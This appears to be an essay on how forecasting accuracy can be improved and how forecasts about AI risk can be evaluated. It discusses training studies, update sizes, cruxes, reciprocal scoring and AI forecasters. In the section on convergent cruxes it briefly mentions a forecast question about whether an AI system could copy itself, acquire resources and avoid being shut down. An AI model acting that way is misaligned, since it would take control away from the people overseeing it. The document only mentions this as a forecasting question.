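The best-tested aid is about an hour of training in probability, which made forecasters of world politics about 10% more accurate. Other methods have changed how people weigh evidence or softened their opinions, but that doesn't show that their forecasts improved. If a sceptic raises her forecast from 0.1% to 5% after a debate about AI, nobody can yet say whether the new forecast is more accurate.

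To find out whether a method works, researchers need many questions with known answers and a way of scoring forecasts. A common choice is the Brier score. In the version that matters here, a forecaster who gave probability *p* to what actually happened scores:

$$2 \times (1-p)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Someone who gave the event an 80% chance scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens.

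### An hour of training

The main experiment ran from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. A university team called the Good Judgment Project won. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attribute the team's lead over the simple average of the crowd to training, incentives for rigorous thinking, elite teams of superforecasters and better ways of combining forecasts.

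The project randomly assigned about half of its forecasters to training, which taught them to construct reference classes, calculate base rates, combine conflicting sources, and update on new information. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) reports that training improved accuracy by roughly 8–10% in each of the project's four seasons.

Because assignment was random, we can be fairly confident that the training caused the gain, but it is much harder to tell which lesson was responsible. In the first year, the project gave another group a different course, on questioning assumptions and imagining best and worst cases, and it helped about as much. In the fourth year, trained forecasters recorded which principles they had used, and the forecasts they explained with comparison classes were more accurate. But they chose when to use a comparison class, and may have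 done so mainly when a good one was available.

Training may also fix the wrong kind of error for AI forecasting. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy* summarises a 2021 study by Satopää and colleagues that separates forecasting error into bias (being consistently too high or too low), lack of information, and noise (random scatter). Most known improvements, including the small one from training, come from reducing noise. If a panel of forecasters underestimates AI progress because its members share a mistaken assumption, reducing noise will bring their forecasts closer together without correcting the underestimate.

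Most participants also had little personal stake in the tournament's questions. Atanasov and colleagues note that the forecasters, who were mostly American, would feel less strongly about who will lead Zimbabwe than about central issues in US politics. The training therefore worked on people who mainly wanted to forecast well, so we can't infer much about how it would work on someone whose career depends on the answer.

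### Small steps

Atanasov and colleagues also studied how 515 of the project's forecasters revised their estimates on 481 questions. They measured how often each person updated and the average size of their updates. For example, someone who goes from 25% to 45% and later to 9% has made updates of 20 and 36 percentage points, an average of 28.

The typical forecaster made two forecasts per question, including the first, and revised by 20 percentage points. Superforecasters made about five, with an average change of 11 points. Among ordinary forecasters, those who made small, frequent updates had an average Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent ones (lower is better). The researchers measured how people updated on half of the questions and how accurate they were on the other half, so a lucky run on a few questions can't explain the difference.

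About 65% of forecasters would have finished with better scores if they had made larger updates. Recalculating everyone's forecasts with updates 20–30% larger improved final accuracy, though only by about 0.3%, while making the updates 30% smaller worsened it by up to 4%. People who made small updates had better first forecasts and so had less to correct, which means their results don't show that people should update in smaller steps.

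Frequent updating is a promising habit to copy. Frequent updaters were no better than others at the start of a question but became more accurate as it went on. They also followed more news links and knew more about politics, so the benefit probably came from what they read as well as how often they revised. Re-entering the same forecast was associated with slightly lower accuracy.

The average forecaster's estimates moved too much according to a second test, which compares how much a forecast moves over time with how uncertain it was at the start. This is compatible with the finding that people moved too little if they underreact to real news and also shift their estimates for no good reason.

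Atanasov and colleagues warn that small revisions may not be linked to accuracy in fields where a single event can completely change the outlook, such as drug trials. AI forecasting is sometimes like this. A forecaster should make a large revision after reading a report she considers eight times as likely to appear if rapid progress is real as if it is not, even though the best forecasters usually make small ones.

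### Considering the opposite

Lord had found that supporters and opponents of the death penalty favoured whichever study suited them. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried to prevent this bias. They told some participants to be as objective as possible while reading the conflicting studies, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The instruction to be objective made little difference, but people who imagined the opposite result no longer showed the bias.

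Someone forecasting AI can do the same. A sceptic who reads that an AI system failed a test could ask whether she would have accepted that test if the system had passed. The exercise is meant to counter the habit of checking only unwelcome evidence, which the saliva experiment showed. But the participants who tried it judged studies and reported their attitudes, and nobody scored them against a correct answer. Forecasters can also take the exercise too far, because a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake than an expected one and sometimes deserves extra checking.

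In 2019 Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes reported that people who took part in forecasting tournaments became more moderate in their political attitudes and also saw their opponents as more moderate. A plausible reason is that participants had to give probabilities that would later be scored against what happened.

More moderate forecasts aren't always more accurate, though. Someone who correctly expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 would have made her forecast worse by changing it to the XPT experts' 2030. The XPT was itself a tournament, and after four months it had barely changed either side's views on extinction.

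### What a crux is worth

Looking for cruxes is meant to keep people from arguing for weeks about a question whose answer wouldn't change anyone's mind. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues and their participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them, spending about ten minutes on each, and spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

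Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two later estimates must average to the one she has now:

$$0.20 \times 6.2\% + 0.80 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

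If they averaged to 30%, she would be expecting the news to raise her estimate, and she should have raised it already.

The value of information measures how much she expects to learn. A simple version is the average size of her revision, which is 0.20 × 18.8 + 0.80 × 4.7, or about 7.5 points. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version, because they consider a change from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%. It starts from the uncertainty in a probability *p*, which in bits is:

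$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Her 25% contains 0.811 bits of uncertainty. That falls to 0.335 if the event happens and rises to 0.878 if it doesn't, so the crux is worth:

$$0.811 - (0.20 \times 0.335 + 0.80 \times 0.878) \approx 0.04 \text{ bits}$$

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.811 bits of her uncertainty, and the crux provides about 5% as much information. For the median concerned participant, the best question in the project was about this informative. The median sceptic's best question provided nearly 10% as much information as certainty would, though she had much less uncertainty to remove.

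A crux also has to be reasonably likely. The median sceptic said that two AI disasters with rising death tolls by 2030 would raise her estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but gave them only a 0.25% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call such alarming but improbable events "red flags", and a sceptic is unlikely to learn much by waiting for one.

The table gives the median answers for some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the estimates in a row may not average out exactly.

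| By 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds dangerous capabilities | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
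| AI alone writes published review articles and top-ten apps | 20% | 21% | 21% | 5% | 0.20% | 0.10% |

Some popular subjects turned out to be poor cruxes. The median person in each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk after learning whether US economic growth averaged more than 4% or whether the government required testing before AI models were released.

The "if no" figures are less reliable than the others because the researchers calculated them instead of asking for them. Forecasters gave only their current estimate, the chance of the crux and their estimate if it happened. In the example, the "if no" figure is (25 − 0.20 × 6.2)/0.80, or 29.7%. This method makes the numbers consistent but can hide a careless answer. If someone says 25% overall, gives the crux a 60% chance and says 40% if it happens, the calculation gives 2.5% if it doesn't. They appear to consider the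 crux almost decisive, but they may not have noticed what their answers implied.

### Cruxes that bring people together

Learning the answer to a question can change both sides' forecasts without reducing their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also looked for convergent cruxes, which are questions whose answers should reduce disagreement. In their hypothetical example, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes an economic explosion by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They disagree by 39 points now, but would disagree by less than one point after learning whether the explosion happened.

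This works because Alice and Bob disagree about how likely the crux is. If they both gave it the same chance, each would expect their own estimate to stay the same on average, so the average gap in percentage points couldn't shrink.

The project's best convergent crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group thought this far more likely than the sceptics did. Participants' answers implied that settling the question would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

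The deadline is 2030, though a positive finding would settle the question sooner. The 5% is a forecast of how people will revise, and they may not revise as they said they would. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a sceptic who imagines an AI system resisting shutdown may picture something that only technically meets the definition, while a concerned participant pictures a system defying a government. When a real case appears, each could say it wasn't what they had imagined.

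Conditional forecasts are easy to misread, too. A participant may say she would be more worried if the government passed strict AI rules, because governments would probably pass them only after something alarming had happened. She doesn't necessarily think the rules would make AI more dangerous.

Writing down cruxes makes it harder for people to explain away unwelcome news, because they can be held to what they wrote. But a forecaster who revises exactly by the numbers she stated will still be wrong if she misjudged what the evidence would mean.

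### Paying people to predict each other

On questions as remote as extinction, researchers can reward people for predicting other forecasters' answers, as the XPT sometimes did. In a stricter version called reciprocal scoring, two panels of good forecasters work separately, and each person earns more the closer her answer is to the other panel's median. If she expects the other panel to reason carefully, she can best predict its answer by reasoning carefully herself. Researchers can therefore reward her this year for work on a question about 2100.

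This rewards agreement whether or not the panels are right. Suppose everyone has read that the XPT's AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction. If both panels answer 3%, everyone earns the full reward, even if the real risk is 0.01% or 30%.

The method can also penalize forecasters for using a new argument. Suppose a forecaster finds an argument that should raise the estimate from 3% to 10%, and she expects 30% of the other panel to find it too. The other 70% will still say 3%, so the median will be 3%, and she will score best by giving that answer. The scoring gives her no reason to raise her forecast unless she expects at least half of the other panel to find the argument.

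Good results on short-run questions wouldn't remove this worry. Polls and past elections help keep a panel's shared beliefs close to reality when it forecasts next year's election, but nothing comparable exists for extinction. Paying sceptics to predict the concerned group's forecasts, and vice versa, is better suited to correcting each group's mistaken ideas about what the other believes.

### AI systems as a second opinion

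AI systems can now supply a forecast or a list of comparable cases in minutes. In a 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, an AI system came third behind two people. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes this as a statistical tie because luck matters so much over one season. A later post on the same blog reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

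On questions about AI itself, Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These underestimates may reflect one large error that affected many related questions at once. He also considers the more troubling possibility that starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly works well in most fields but badly for AI, where people who reasoned from one big idea, such as the steady gains from larger models, did better. If so, a forecaster who consults an AI system about AI timelines may find that it repeats her own error.

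She can't easily fix this with a better prompt. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that an AI forecaster asked to assume a fast-timelines view just gives higher estimates on every AI question, without working out what the view implies. A forecaster would also need conditional questions to evaluate cruxes. When the institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Its staff expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

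An AI system's reference class is easier to check than its probability. If the system bases a 10% forecast on three of thirty comparable occupations having disappeared, a person who is shown this can look up the thirty and object to some of them, rather than having to decide how much to trust the 10% alone.

It is less clear whether these systems revise sensibly themselves. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested four 2025 models on questions about events in the first half of that year, first without news and then with up to ten news extracts per question. With the news, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% on sport but fell from 68% to 52% on technology. Each field had only 25 questions, so the fall amounts to four answers. One model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after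 reading headlines that such a rise was likely. People make the same mistake when a vivid report leads them to disregard what usually happens.

Small models may instead revise too little. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) showed models news on each of 203 Metaculus questions, often several times as events developed, and compared their revisions with those of the human crowd. The models usually moved less than the crowd, and even the best matched its direction (up, down or no change) only about 35% of the time. Showing them the crowd's forecast produced no measurable improvement. The models were tiny by current standards, though, and Yuan and colleagues measured agreement with the crowd, which isn't always right, rather than accuracy.

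Averaging helps AI systems as it helps people. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, 86% of the winners in an autumn 2025 contest for AI forecasters combined several forecasts. But ten AI opinions are worth far less than ten independent ones. If *n* forecasts have equally large errors and any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies the typical error by:

$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

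Averaging ten forecasts with independent errors reduces the error by 68%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for systems trained on much the same text, averaging reduces it by only 9%.
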